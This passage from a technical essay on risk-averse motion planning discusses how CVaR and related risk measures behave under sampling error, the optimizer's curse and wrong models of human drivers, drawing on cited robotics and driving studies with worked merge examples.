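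Entropic risk meets both of those axioms, so its errors stay bounded too. Mean-variance does not meet both, and small errors in the costs can change its score a lot. With λ at 1, equally likely costs of 1 and 99 score 2,451, but a robot that mistook them for 0 and 100 would get 2,550, a difference of 99. Queeney and Benosman's method of training robots also needs positive homogeneity, which lets them move the discount on future costs outside the risk measure. That is a good reason to use a homogeneous measure with their method, but it does not make other measures irrational.

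Wongpiromsarn gives each driving rule its own scale, such as metres for leaving the lane, instead of a common unit. Each rule also has its own risk measure and tolerance. The only axiom a risk measure must satisfy is monotonicity, so even value at risk is allowed. The designer has to rank the rules instead of weighting them. Once the risk of a collision exceeds its tolerance, no improvement in comfort can make up for a further increase in that risk.

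### Does a robot need to diversify?

Subadditivity has critics in finance as well. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that a subadditive measure can allow the expected shortfall of funds to rise when two companies merge. The same can happen to Majumdar and Pavone's agency. Suppose two owners each have a robot with an independent 20% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. CVaR at 10% is $100,000 for each robot, so the two deposits cover all possible damage. If the owners merge their businesses, CVaR for both robots together, and so the deposit, is only $140,000. There is now a 4% chance that the robots cause $200,000 of damage and the deposit falls $60,000 short.

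The paper proposes an additional condition to protect the regulator, and finds that value at risk meets it at a suitable confidence level. This is a serious objection to using subadditivity to set deposits. The objection is weaker when subadditivity is used to rank a robot's plans, because no money is set aside and nobody is left unpaid.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves question whether two of the six axioms, subadditivity and comonotone additivity, suit low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot whose cost has two parts, one for leaning away from upright and one for looking away from a target. Subadditivity compares the risk of the total cost with the risks of the parts, as if the robot could do one task without the other. But the robot's head and torso are attached, so it can't separate the tasks. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that designers might drop or replace both axioms for such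 tasks, while the other four should arguably apply to any robot.

The same doubt applies to the traffic-weaving planner, because a car can't separate its risk of collision from its progress towards the other lane. But an engineer can reach the same family of measures without splitting the cost, by sorting a plan's possible total costs and requiring that worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. This rule needs a justification other than diversification. The plan with the ten-billion cost provides one, because it shows that an engineer can overlook a disaster in a single plan if the measure gives the worst futures less weight than the others.

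## How many sampled responses are enough?

These risk measures are defined on a plan's full cost distribution, but a planner that samples responses can only estimate them from the costs it samples. In the merge example, the other driver refuses to yield 3% of the time. If the planner draws 16 responses, the chance that none is a refusal is 61%. With 30 responses, it is still 40%. When the sample contains no refusals, every sampled cost is 2, so the mean, the maximum, and CVaR at any tail fraction are all 2, and even a worst-case planner goes first.

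### Responses that never appear in the sample

A response with probability p is absent from all n samples with probability (1 − p)^n:

| Probability of the response | Absent from 10 samples | Absent from 16 | Absent from 30 | Absent from 1,024 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 19% | 4% | Almost never | 29 |
| 3% | 74% | 61% | 40% | Almost never | 99 |
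| 1% | 90% | 85% | 74% | 0.003% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 36% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the probability.

Too few samples can also hide the difference between aggregates. Waiting costs 6 for certain, so the car goes first whenever the estimated score of going is below 6. The next table gives the share of draws in which the car goes first.

| Samples | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 10% | Worst case |
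|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 16 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 30 | 77% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,024 | 97% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Exact distribution | Always | Never | Never |

With 16 samples, the three planners make the same choice in every possible draw. They all go if the sample contains no collision and all wait if it contains one, because a single collision raises even the mean to 8.1. An engineer who compared them at this sample size might wrongly conclude that the choice of aggregate doesn't matter. The risk-neutral planner can still go with one collision in the sample only if there are at least 25 samples.

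### Why a tail needs more samples than a mean

Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, review how to estimate both measures by simulation. The standard estimate of CVaR applies the earlier minimisation formula to the n sampled costs, with s set to their value at risk, v:

estimated CVaR = v + (1/(α × n)) × (sum of max(cost − v, 0) over the samples)

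With α at 10%, 16 samples can give only three estimates. With no collisions the estimate is 2. With one, v is 2 and the estimate is 2 + 98/1.6, or 63.25. With two or more it is 100. None of these is close to the true value of 31.4.

The estimate is also slightly too low on average, at 28.6, because fitting the threshold s to the sample instead of the true distribution lowers the result. The bias is greatest with a single sample. CVaR is then just the cost of that sample, which averages 4.94 over many draws, so a risk-averse planner that draws only one response behaves like a risk-neutral one.

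For larger samples, the typical error of the mean is the standard deviation of the cost divided by √n. The typical error of CVaR is about

(1/α) × (standard deviation of max(cost − value at risk, 0)) / √n

With 1,024 samples, the estimated cost of going first has an error of about 0.52 in the mean and 5.2 in CVaR. Matching the mean's absolute error would take 100 times as many samples for CVaR. Because CVaR is a larger number than the mean, matching the mean's percentage error takes only about 2.5 times as many. If costs are normally distributed instead, matching the absolute error takes 3.7 times as many samples at an α of 10% and 21 times as many at 1%.

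These are typical errors. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* proves a limit that holds for any costs between 0 and 1. In that 2020 paper, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

CVaR − estimate ≤ max( √(12 × CVaR × L / (5αn)), 3L/(αn) ) + CVaR × ( √(L/(2αn)) + L/(3αn) )

where L is log(1/δ). The number of samples appears only in the product αn, the expected number of samples in the tail, so a planner that cuts its tail fraction from 10% to 1% needs ten times as many samples to keep the same guarantee. If we divide the merge costs by 100 to fit the required range and set δ to 0.05, 1,024 samples guarantee with 90% probability that the estimate is at most 19 below the true CVaR, in the original units. With 16 samples, the limit is larger than the cost of a collision and so guarantees nothing.

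Both formulas assume that the samples come from the distribution of interest. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) covers samples from a substitute distribution, if we can bound how much the two differ. More samples then reduce the sampling error, at a rate of 1/√n, but not the difference between the distributions.

### The optimizer's curse

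A real planner estimates the cost of thousands of uncertain plans, not just one, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which creates a further error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that we should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. This is because choosing the best estimate selects for options whose estimates are too favourable as well as for options that are good.

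If three plans have the same true cost and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. This gap grows to 2.0 standard deviations with 30 plans and about 3.6 with 4,096. The curse weakens when some plans are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

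*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show why this bias arises. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the truly best plan, which is right on average. So, on average, the lowest estimate is no higher than the true cost of the best plan, which is no higher than the true cost of the plan the planner chose.

The traffic-weaving planner of Schmerling and colleagues is exposed to the curse in its first pass, which shortlists 32 of 4,096 plans from only 16 samples each. A simple example shows what the second pass, with 1,024 samples per plan, can and can't correct. Suppose half of the plans resemble going first and cost 2, except for a 3% chance of a collision, which costs 100 instead. The other half are cautious and always cost 3. The cautious plans are better on average, at 3 against 4.94.

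In the first pass, about 1,258 of the 2,048 risky plans show no collision and score 2. These rank ahead of all the cautious plans, so the 32-place shortlist contains only risky plans. The second pass finds around 31 collisions for each shortlisted plan, which corrects most of the error. It still chooses the plan that has the lowest estimate by chance, about 3.9 instead of the true 4.94. Rescoring can't recover the cautious plans because the first pass has already eliminated them.

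The example is deliberately harsh. Many of the 4,096 real plans are nearly identical, so dropping one does little harm if a similar one stays on the shortlist. But if a whole family of plans has a slightly higher cost in the usual case and is much safer in a rare one, the first pass tends to remove them all. An engineer could protect against this by reserving some places on the shortlist for different kinds of manoeuvre.

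Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. This produces a more accurate cost estimate for the winning plan but often doesn't change which plan wins. If all plans have the same number of samples, the same noise and the same prior expectation, the correction moves every estimate towards the same value and preserves their order. It can change the decision when an uncertain plan is compared with one of known cost, such as waiting. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, likewise finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to choose well.

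Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, instead measure how much a planner overestimates the gap between the car and other road users when it follows its chosen plan. For each recorded drive, they subtract the smallest actual gap from the gap predicted for the chosen plan. They then find a correction large enough to cover the overestimate in at least 90% of new drives, and subtract it from future predictions. Because the correction is calibrated only on chosen plans, it accounts for the optimizer's curse as well as the sampling error.

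The test used 300 drives from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The correction was 1.43 metres when the software predicted a single future, and 0.03 metres when it used the CVaR of the gap, which is the average of the smallest gaps across sampled futures. CVaR also raised the share of plans certified as free of contact from 68.7% to 87.3%. The guarantee holds only if new drives resemble the calibration drives and the software stays unchanged. It also doesn't change which plan the planner chooses, even if the planner discarded a better one.

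### Training the forecaster to be pessimistic

A small sample can miss rare, costly responses, so the forecaster could generate them more often. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022), short for risk-aware prediction, trains a forecaster to exaggerate the probability of these responses just enough that a plain average of the costs equals the CVaR. An existing risk-neutral planner can then use the new forecaster without changing its search.

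Let p be the ordinary distribution of responses and q the pessimistic one. The constraint is

average cost under q = CVaR of the cost under p

In the merge example, with α at 10%, the right-hand side is 31.4. If q gives a collision probability of r, the left-hand side is 2 + 98r, so r must be 30%. The forecaster has to generate the refusal to yield ten times as often as it really happens. A sample of 16 responses then misses it 0.3% of the time, compared with 61% at the true rate of 3%.

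With more than two possible responses, many distributions satisfy the constraint, including absurd ones in which a single response always happens. RAP therefore looks for the q that is closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = average under q of log(q/p)

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as q gives more probability to responses that are rare under p. If q could take any form, the solution would be p with each response's probability multiplied by exp(λ × its cost) for some λ, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Entropic risk gives sampled futures weights of the same form.

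In practice, a neural network finds an approximate solution. The ordinary forecaster belongs to the same family as the traffic-weaving network: it draws a hidden variable z and decodes it into a predicted path. Here z is continuous and has a normal distribution. RAP keeps this forecaster fixed and trains a second encoder, which shifts and reshapes the distribution of z. One training step works as follows:

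1. Take a recorded scene, a motion for the robot and a random level of risk aversion.
2. Draw values of z from the ordinary distribution, decode them into paths, and estimate the CVaR of the resulting costs.
3. Give the person's past movement, the risk level and the robot's motion to the second encoder, which returns a new mean and variance for z.
4. Draw values of z from this new distribution, decode them with the same decoder, and average their costs.
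5. Adjust the second encoder to reduce a weighted sum of two penalties, one for the gap between that average and the CVaR, and one for the divergence.

The weight on the gap grows during training, so the constraint gradually becomes stricter. The penalty rises in proportion to an underestimate of risk, but only logarithmically for a large overestimate. Because the risk level is an input, an engineer can change it without retraining.

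The method moves the heavy sampling from driving time to training time. Step 2 used 64 and later 256 samples, and training the second encoder took four days and ten hours on one graphics card, compared with just over six hours for the ordinary forecaster.

### What the few-sample experiment found

Nishimura and colleagues tested RAP in a simulation where a car drives along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses, either slowly or quickly. The planner starts from an initial plan and draws its predictions once. It then tries 100 variations of the plan, averages the best 30, and repeats this ten times. The objective adds the risk of collision to a penalty for deviating from a steady speed of 14 metres per second.

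One version of the planner used RAP's pessimistic predictions and a plain average, and the other used ordinary predictions and the standard CVaR estimate. Over 500 episodes, RAP's collision cost, which is high when a collision is close in both time and distance, stayed low however few predictions the planner drew. With fewer than 16 predictions, ordinary CVaR planning had a markedly higher collision cost but kept closer to its target speed, because it underestimated the risk and so gave more weight to speed. In one episode with a single prediction, the CVaR car nearly hit the pedestrian, while the RAP car slowed slightly and kept its distance.

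We would also expect this from the optimizer's curse. The planner compares about 1,000 trajectories against the same handful of predictions, so it can pick one that happens to avoid those predicted responses but few others. RAP reduces the harm by using the few predictions to cover dangerous responses.

The experiment is less informative about rare events. Slow and fast walking were equally likely in the training data, so even four ordinary samples would miss the more dangerous of the two only 6% of the time. The result shows that RAP helps with a small sample when the dangerous behaviour is common. (A further test used pedestrians who walked more slowly than those in training, but that changes the accuracy of the model.)

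Nishimura and colleagues warn that RAP may still underestimate risk close to the worst case and may be unsuitable for extremely unlikely catastrophes. The training loop is probably part of the reason. A response with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 256 samples 77% of the time, so the CVaR that the encoder learns to match is usually too low.

Results on real traffic point the same way. The researchers trained a larger version on interactions between pairs of road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They compared the average cost of four pessimistic predictions with a CVaR computed from many ordinary ones:

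| Tail fraction | Average error in the risk | Average size of the error | Final position error, best of 16 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected cost) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 3.8 m |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 5.3 m |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.43 | 10.1 m |
| Worst case | −0.22 | 0.60 | 11.6 m |

As the tail fraction shrinks to 5%, overestimates and underestimates of risk still nearly cancel out, but the errors in individual scenes grow. For the worst case, the forecaster underestimates risk on average. Position error also rises, mostly by design, because the forecaster is meant to predict more dangerous behavior than people usually show. However, some predicted paths were unrealistic.

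Another weakness of the Waymo version was that the encoder received only the past movement of the car treated as the robot, because the car's recorded future movement would have revealed information about what the other driver did. The encoder therefore had to infer the robot's plan. In one scene, it predicted a path that would have been dangerous if the robot had gone straight ahead, but the robot didn't. A planner could avoid this by supplying its candidate plan. The planner in the simulation did so, but it supplied only its initial plan, so the predictions may not have been the most dangerous ones for the plan it finally chose. The Waymo test didn't include a planner, so it can't show whether RAP would prevent collisions in real traffic.

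### Other ways to plan on few samples

Importance sampling also draws dangerous responses more often, but then corrects for it. Suppose the software draws refusals to yield 30% of the time instead of 3%. It multiplies the cost of each sampled collision by 0.03/0.30, or 0.1, and the cost of each smooth merge by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.39. The average of these weighted costs is an unbiased estimate of the true expected cost, 4.94. This estimate is as accurate as an ordinary average of about 25 times as many samples.

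RAP leaves out the weights so that the exaggerated probabilities affect the estimate. This is simpler for the planner, which never has to calculate how likely a sampled path was under either distribution. Importance sampling is more flexible because the same weighted samples can be used to estimate an expected cost or a CVaR, and they remain valid if an engineer changes the cost function, whereas RAP's encoder would need retraining.

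Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, argue that importance sampling doesn't help if the forecaster underestimates how probable a rare behaviour is. For each candidate plan, their method draws two ordinary predictions from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic paths step by step. It also draws eight predictions that it steers towards a collision with the plan. The plan's score is the unweighted average cost over all ten.

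The test scenarios had pedestrians stepping into the road and drivers running red lights. The score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and comfort, and drops to zero if the car is at fault in a collision.

| Planner | All scenarios | One pedestrian, running | One pedestrian, walking slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100 |
| CVaR, α = 50% | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 |
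| Expected cost with steered predictions | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100 |

Needless caution is risky with a slow walker, because a car that slows down arrives just as the pedestrian enters its lane. The two ordinary predictions seem to matter here, since the score in the single-pedestrian scenarios fell from 87.1 to 62.1 when all ten predictions were steered towards a collision.

However, the 80% weight on steered predictions doesn't reflect how likely they are. If the model can be steered into a collision that costs 100, going first in the merge scores at least 80 whether the chance of that collision is 3% or one in a million. Only the diffusion model's tendency to produce realistic paths limits how unlikely a steered collision can be. Every scenario also included someone behaving dangerously, so the scores are weak evidence of how the planner would behave in ordinary traffic.

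Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* that ordinary sampling can be enough. Their planner draws ten futures from a diffusion model and penalises the CVaR of how far the car intrudes on a safe distance. With α at 10%, only the worst of the ten futures counts at each moment in the plan. They reason that vehicles can do only a few distinct things and that the model concentrates on the likely ones, so a small sample covers them.

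Increasing the number of samples from five to ten or twenty brought no clear benefit. On recorded data from Waymo, the planned path hit another road user in 1.09% of cases with five samples, 0.96% with ten and 1.30% with twenty. When the car drove through 100 replayed scenes, it succeeded in 94, 96 and 95 of them respectively. But the comparison changes more than the number of samples, because the planner rounds the worst 10% of futures up to a whole sample. With five samples, it therefore plans for the worst 20%.

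A model that concentrates on likely behaviour is also more likely to leave out the unlikely behaviour that CVaR is meant to account for. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions lack diversity in some scenes. Their test could hardly show the consequences, because if one scene in every 33 contained a dangerous response, their 100 scenes would include only about three.

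## Does risk aversion protect against a wrong model of people?

A planner that draws enough samples recovers the distribution in its response model, but real people may not follow that distribution. Suppose the model in the merge example gives a 3% chance that the other driver won't yield, and the true chance is 8%. Going first then has a true expected cost of 9.84, compared with 6 for waiting, but a risk-neutral planner still goes first because it uses the model's 3%. Drawing more samples can't correct the model's error, because they all come from the same model.

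A planner that uses CVaR at 10% waits, so risk aversion can make up for model errors, but only those of a certain kind and size.

### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call uncertainty "risk" when we know the probabilities and "ambiguity" when we are unsure of them. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example of ambiguity in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they expect more than 30 black balls.

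Someone who judged each bet by its least favourable mix would make both choices. They would prefer red to black because 30 balls are red whatever the mix, while there might be no black balls. They would prefer black or yellow to red or yellow because the first bet always has 60 winning balls, while the second might have only 30.

CVaR computed from a single response model can't produce this pattern, because it depends only on the probabilities in that model. It treats a 3% chance of a collision the same whether the estimate comes from a million recorded merges or from thirty.

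Engineers similarly distinguish variability that no amount of data would remove from ignorance that more evidence could reduce. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that ignorance can be worse than an inaccurate probability, because the model may not represent the dangerous possibility at all.

### CVaR as a worst case over models

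Although CVaR starts from one model, we can also read it as a precaution against that model being wrong. Every coherent risk measure has what mathematicians call a dual form:

ρ(C) = the maximum over q in Q of E_q[C]

Here E_q[C] is the expected cost if responses follow the distribution q. Q is the ambiguity set, a set of alternatives to the model's own distribution p. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that satisfies

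q(response) ≤ p(response) / α for every response

With α at 10%, a distribution in the set can make each response at most ten times as likely as it is in the model. In the merge, the worst such distribution raises the chance of a collision from 3% to 30%. The expected cost is then 31.4, the same as the CVaR.

The cap follows from the minimisation form of CVaR. For any threshold s and any q that respects the cap,

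E_q[C] ≤ s + E_q[max(C − s, 0)] ≤ s + (1/α) × E_p[max(C − s, 0)]

The first step holds because C never exceeds s + max(C − s, 0), and the second because q raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/α. CVaR is the lowest value the right-hand side can take, so no q in the set gives a higher expected cost than CVaR. The q that puts as much probability as the cap allows on the worst outcomes gives an expected cost equal to CVaR.

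Other measures correspond to other sets. The set for entropic value at risk contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from p is at most log(1/α). With α at 10%, this lets the chance of a collision rise from 3% to almost 80%, which is why that measure was so much more cautious. Entropic risk isn't coherent and has no such set. It allows any q but charges for the divergence:

entropic risk = the maximum over q of { E_q[C] − (1/θ) × divergence of q from p }

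The dual form of CVaR guarantees that a plan's true expected cost is at most its CVaR if no response is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the model. In the merge, the risk-neutral planner goes first only if the modelled chance of a collision is at most 4.1%, and the CVaR planner only if it is at most 0.41%. The next table compares each planner's choice with the choice that has the lower true expected cost.

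| Modelled chance | True chance | Better choice | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | Wait | Go | Wait |
| 0.1% | 8% | Wait | Go | Go |
| 3% | 3% | Go | Go | Wait |
| 8% | 3% | Go | Wait | Wait |

CVaR avoids the mistake in the first row because the true chance is less than three times the modelled one. In the second row, the true chance is 80 times the modelled one, and both planners go. The third row shows the drawback of this protection, which applies whenever the model is right. In the fourth row, the model already exaggerates the danger, so adding pessimism can't help.

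A smaller α widens the set. At α = 1%, the cap is a factor of 100, and the car goes first only if the modelled chance is below 0.041%. But no α protects against a response that the model gives zero probability, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

### A test with slower pedestrians

Nishimura and colleagues tested this protection in the crossing simulation they built for RAP, their deliberately pessimistic forecaster. After training, they made the pedestrians 25% slower on average and changed nothing else. The table gives the average collision cost over 500 episodes. The risk-averse planners used a tail fraction of 5%.

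| Planner | Pedestrians | Predictions | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | As in training | 64 | 0.23 |
| Risk-neutral | 25% slower | 64 | 0.44 |
| CVaR in the planner | 25% slower | 64 | 0.37 |
| Average cost with RAP | 25% slower | 64 | 0.34 |
| CVaR in the planner | 25% slower | 1 | 0.46 |
| Average cost with RAP | 25% slower | 1 | 0.34 |

The slowdown nearly doubled the risk-neutral planner's collision cost. Using CVaR in the planner removed about a third of the increase, and RAP removed about half. The difference between the two methods is small given the margin of 0.02 on each figure. The difference is much larger with a single prediction, because the CVaR of one sample is just the cost of that sample.

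It is hard to tell how much of the gain is specific to the slower pedestrians. A cautious planner may have a lower collision cost at any walking speed, and the results table gives the cost at the original speed only for the risk-neutral planner.

The change also suited a pessimistic planner. Slow walking was the more dangerous of the two behaviours in the training data, so exaggerating danger meant predicting more slow walkers, and the pedestrians did become slower. If they had instead started turning back halfway across, which never happened in the training data, neither method would have had a basis for predicting it.

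### How badly models misjudge rare behaviour

Models of real drivers can be wrong by much more than a tenfold allowance would cover. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) fitted several kinds of model to highD, a dataset of car movements filmed by drones above German highways.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could. Every test recording had close matches in the training data, with similar surroundings and almost the same path over the first two seconds. The models were also given the lane each car would end up in. Their predictions had to be accurate for only two seconds at a time, on the assumption that the robot would then replan.

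A normal distribution was roughly adequate for behaviour with a probability of at least 1%. Below that, the models' probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better on rare behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which draws a boundary around a chosen share of the recorded paths without assuming a particular distribution. It did much better than the normal distribution when the boundary left out more than 10% of paths, but got rapidly worse as the excluded share shrank, because few or no recordings lay beyond the boundary.

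These errors matter because driving consists of many short stretches. If a car has a 0.001 chance of a safety violation in every ten seconds, it will average one about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues put the figure for human drivers below 10⁻⁷, which means more than three years of non-stop driving per violation, and argue that robots need 10⁻⁸. The planners they surveyed used figures no lower than 0.001.

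More data helps, but slowly. The smallest probability that quantile regression could predict accurately fell in proportion to the amount of data. Extending that trend to 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving, and all cars and trucks in the United States together drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A theoretical lower bound on the data required grows at a similar rate, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that another method would need much less.

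This is a problem even if the engineer promises no particular level of safety. Suppose the car should go first only if the chance of a collision is below one in a million. The engineer could raise the collision cost to about 4 million or use CVaR with a tiny α. Either way, the decision then depends on whether a modelled probability is above or below a very small number. Making the robot more cautious therefore makes its decisions depend on the probabilities that the model estimates least reliably.

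Part of this criticism doesn't apply to newer forecasters. SMART and the diffusion models in recent planners can generate several distinct manoeuvres, and they don't model human behaviour as a normal distribution. Training sets have also grown. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network at Waymo on 1.9 billion vehicles from 19 million scenes. If one driver in 100 million behaved a certain way, a dataset of that size would contain about 19 examples, spread across different kinds of road. Those examples might be enough to show that the behaviour exists, but a model could hardly learn from them when to expect it.

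A better average score doesn't show that a forecaster has learned such cases either, because ordinary driving dominates the usual accuracy measures. Ma and colleagues warn that training for likelihood or realism may suppress the rare evidence that should change a robot's action. They suggest checking instead whether the robot's preferred action changes when the evidence is varied, for example by removing one predicted response.

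Cheng and colleagues deliberately excluded distribution shift by testing only on cases that resembled the training data. Drivers in another country, or drivers who behave differently around robots, would cause errors beyond those the study measured.

### What people did and what they would do

Another kind of error can remain even with unlimited data from the right roads. A response model is trained on what people did when someone else acted a certain way, but the planner must predict what they would do if the robot acted that way. The two can differ because human drivers choose their actions for reasons.

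Suppose half of approaching drivers are willing to yield. Human drivers who want to merge can usually tell who is willing from cues that the recordings leave out, such as eye contact. They go first in front of 90% of the willing drivers but only 0.2% of the unwilling ones. The other driver was therefore unwilling in only 0.22% of the recorded merges in which someone went first, and this share would be even smaller if the human drivers had been more careful. A model that fits these recordings perfectly predicts a 0.22% chance of a collision from going first, so both the risk-neutral planner and the CVaR planner go. But a robot that can't read the cues and always goes first will meet an unwilling driver half of the time.

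In the notation of causal inference, the model has learned P(response | plan), but the planner needs P(response | do(plan)). The "do" means that something outside the situation sets the plan, so the plan carries no information about the other driver. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls it self-delusion when a system confuses the two and treats its own action as evidence about a hidden factor. Here that factor is the other driver's willingness, and the two probabilities are equal if the system can observe it.

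The plan can also leak information about the future. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows this with two simulated cars approaching the same point. Both start 15 metres away, the human's car at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. At every moment, the car that would arrive later is supposed to give way. The robot evaluates a plan to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second and go first.

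Tang and colleagues calculated the human's response in two ways. First, they assumed that people drive both cars and looked only at cases where the slower car accelerates like this. In those cases, the other driver always yielded and the cars never collided. A driver rarely keeps accelerating without seeing the other car slow down, so when the slower car completes the acceleration, the other driver has given way. Second, they forced the robot to carry out the plan whatever the human did. Human drivers then sometimes didn't yield, and those who did began braking much later.

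Switching from expected cost to a risk measure doesn't help here. The first calculation contains no collisions, so the plan looks safe on its expected cost, its CVaR and even its worst case. The same error can affect the branch probabilities in a plan that branches on what people do.

Tang and colleagues also found an information leak in Trajectron++, the forecaster from the crowd experiments, when they tested it on recorded city traffic. They divided the robot's six-second future into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other people's first two seconds. The last two parts should contribute nothing, because people can't react to movements that haven't happened yet, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. The network's hidden variable depended on the robot's whole plan, so later movements could influence earlier predictions. When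 Tang and colleagues removed that dependence, the contribution of the later parts fell to almost zero.

Models with the leak score better on ordinary accuracy tests. The original Trajectron++ improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4% over a network that ignored the robot's plan, while the corrected version improved it by only 4.8%. The test recordings have the same bias as the training data, because the car treated as the robot was also reacting to everyone else.

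The same question applies to the Waymo network, which Tolstaya and colleagues designed to answer queries such as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" They trained and tested it by supplying the recorded future of one vehicle, which reduced the average error for other vehicles by about 10%. The test can't show how much of that reduction came from real influence between drivers and how much from clues in the recording about what the other drivers had already done.

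Feeding the plan to the forecaster one step at a time stops the leak, because each predicted movement then depends only on what the robot has done so far. Mustafa et al. and Distelzweig et al. both query SMART this way. Distelzweig et al., who adapted SMART without retraining it, say that most forecasters still ignore the robot's plan.

However, step-by-step prediction doesn't supply missing cues, such as eye contact, or missing data about actions that human drivers avoid. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner can't exploit predictions that have no basis. Ma and colleagues want developers to state their causal assumptions and, where possible, support them with interactive simulation or experiments.

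### Other protections against a wrong model

Several methods address model error more directly than a risk measure does. Each gives a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR from one model | The true expected cost is at most the CVaR | No response is more than 1/α times as likely as in the model |
| Explicit ambiguity set | A safety limit holds for every distribution in the set | The true distribution is in the set |
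| Conformal calibration | Errors stay within a margin in a chosen share of new cases | New cases are like the calibration cases |
| Robust conformal calibration | The same, despite some change in behaviour | The change is no larger than a chosen limit |
| Separate safety layer | The robot stays in a safe state | People stay within assumed physical or behavioural limits |

An engineer can choose the ambiguity set directly instead of accepting the one implied by CVaR. For example, the set could let the chance of a collision rise by five percentage points instead of tenfold. A modelled chance of 0.1% would then count as 5.1%, and the car would wait. This covers responses to which the model gives zero probability. But the car would also wait when the modelled chance of a collision is zero, so no evidence could make going first acceptable.

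A better set is wide when data is scarce and narrow when it is plentiful. Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, include every distribution within a certain distance of their estimate, where the distance depends on how much the two distributions' averages can differ over a class of smooth functions. Their car must keep the CVaR of coming too close within a limit for every distribution in the set. The estimate depends on the robot's plan, so the set moves as the plan changes. With N random samples, the true distribution lies within

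√(K/N) + √(2K × log(1/δ) / N)

of the sampled one with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is a constant. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the set ten times narrower. This is how ambiguity should behave, and CVaR's fixed factor of 1/α doesn't do it.

The formula covers errors from having too few samples, but it doesn't cover changes in how people behave. Someone has to guess a radius for those. The formula also assumes random samples, whereas Rahaman and colleagues searched for the training examples that gave the best fit. In practice, they set the radius by resampling their data because the formula is too conservative.

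The simulated training data avoided the confusion between prediction and intervention. The robot car ignored the other car during data collection, so its path contained no information about what the other driver was going to do. Nobody could safely collect data this way on a public road.

Conformal methods measure a model's errors against actual outcomes and add a margin to match. With 99 calibration cases, a margin equal to the 90th smallest error will cover a new case with a probability of at least 90%. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since a worse model gets a larger margin. But the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that it differs from them only by chance.

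Chang and Ahmed's clearance certificates show how this differs from risk aversion. Their guarantee comes entirely from calibration, and CVaR only makes the margin smaller. When the permitted failure rate fell from 10% to 5%, the margin grew to 3.66 metres with a single predicted future but only to 0.24 metres with CVaR. The single-future margin also ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, so a margin from one city may be far too small in another.

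Calibration is still limited by the shortage of rare events. With n calibration cases, the lowest failure rate the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.7% for Chang and Ahmed's 150 drives. Certifying a rate of 10⁻⁸ would require almost 100 million cases. Calibration also doesn't establish how people would react to the robot, because Chang and Ahmed measured the gaps against recorded traffic, which had responded to the original car, not to the chosen plan.

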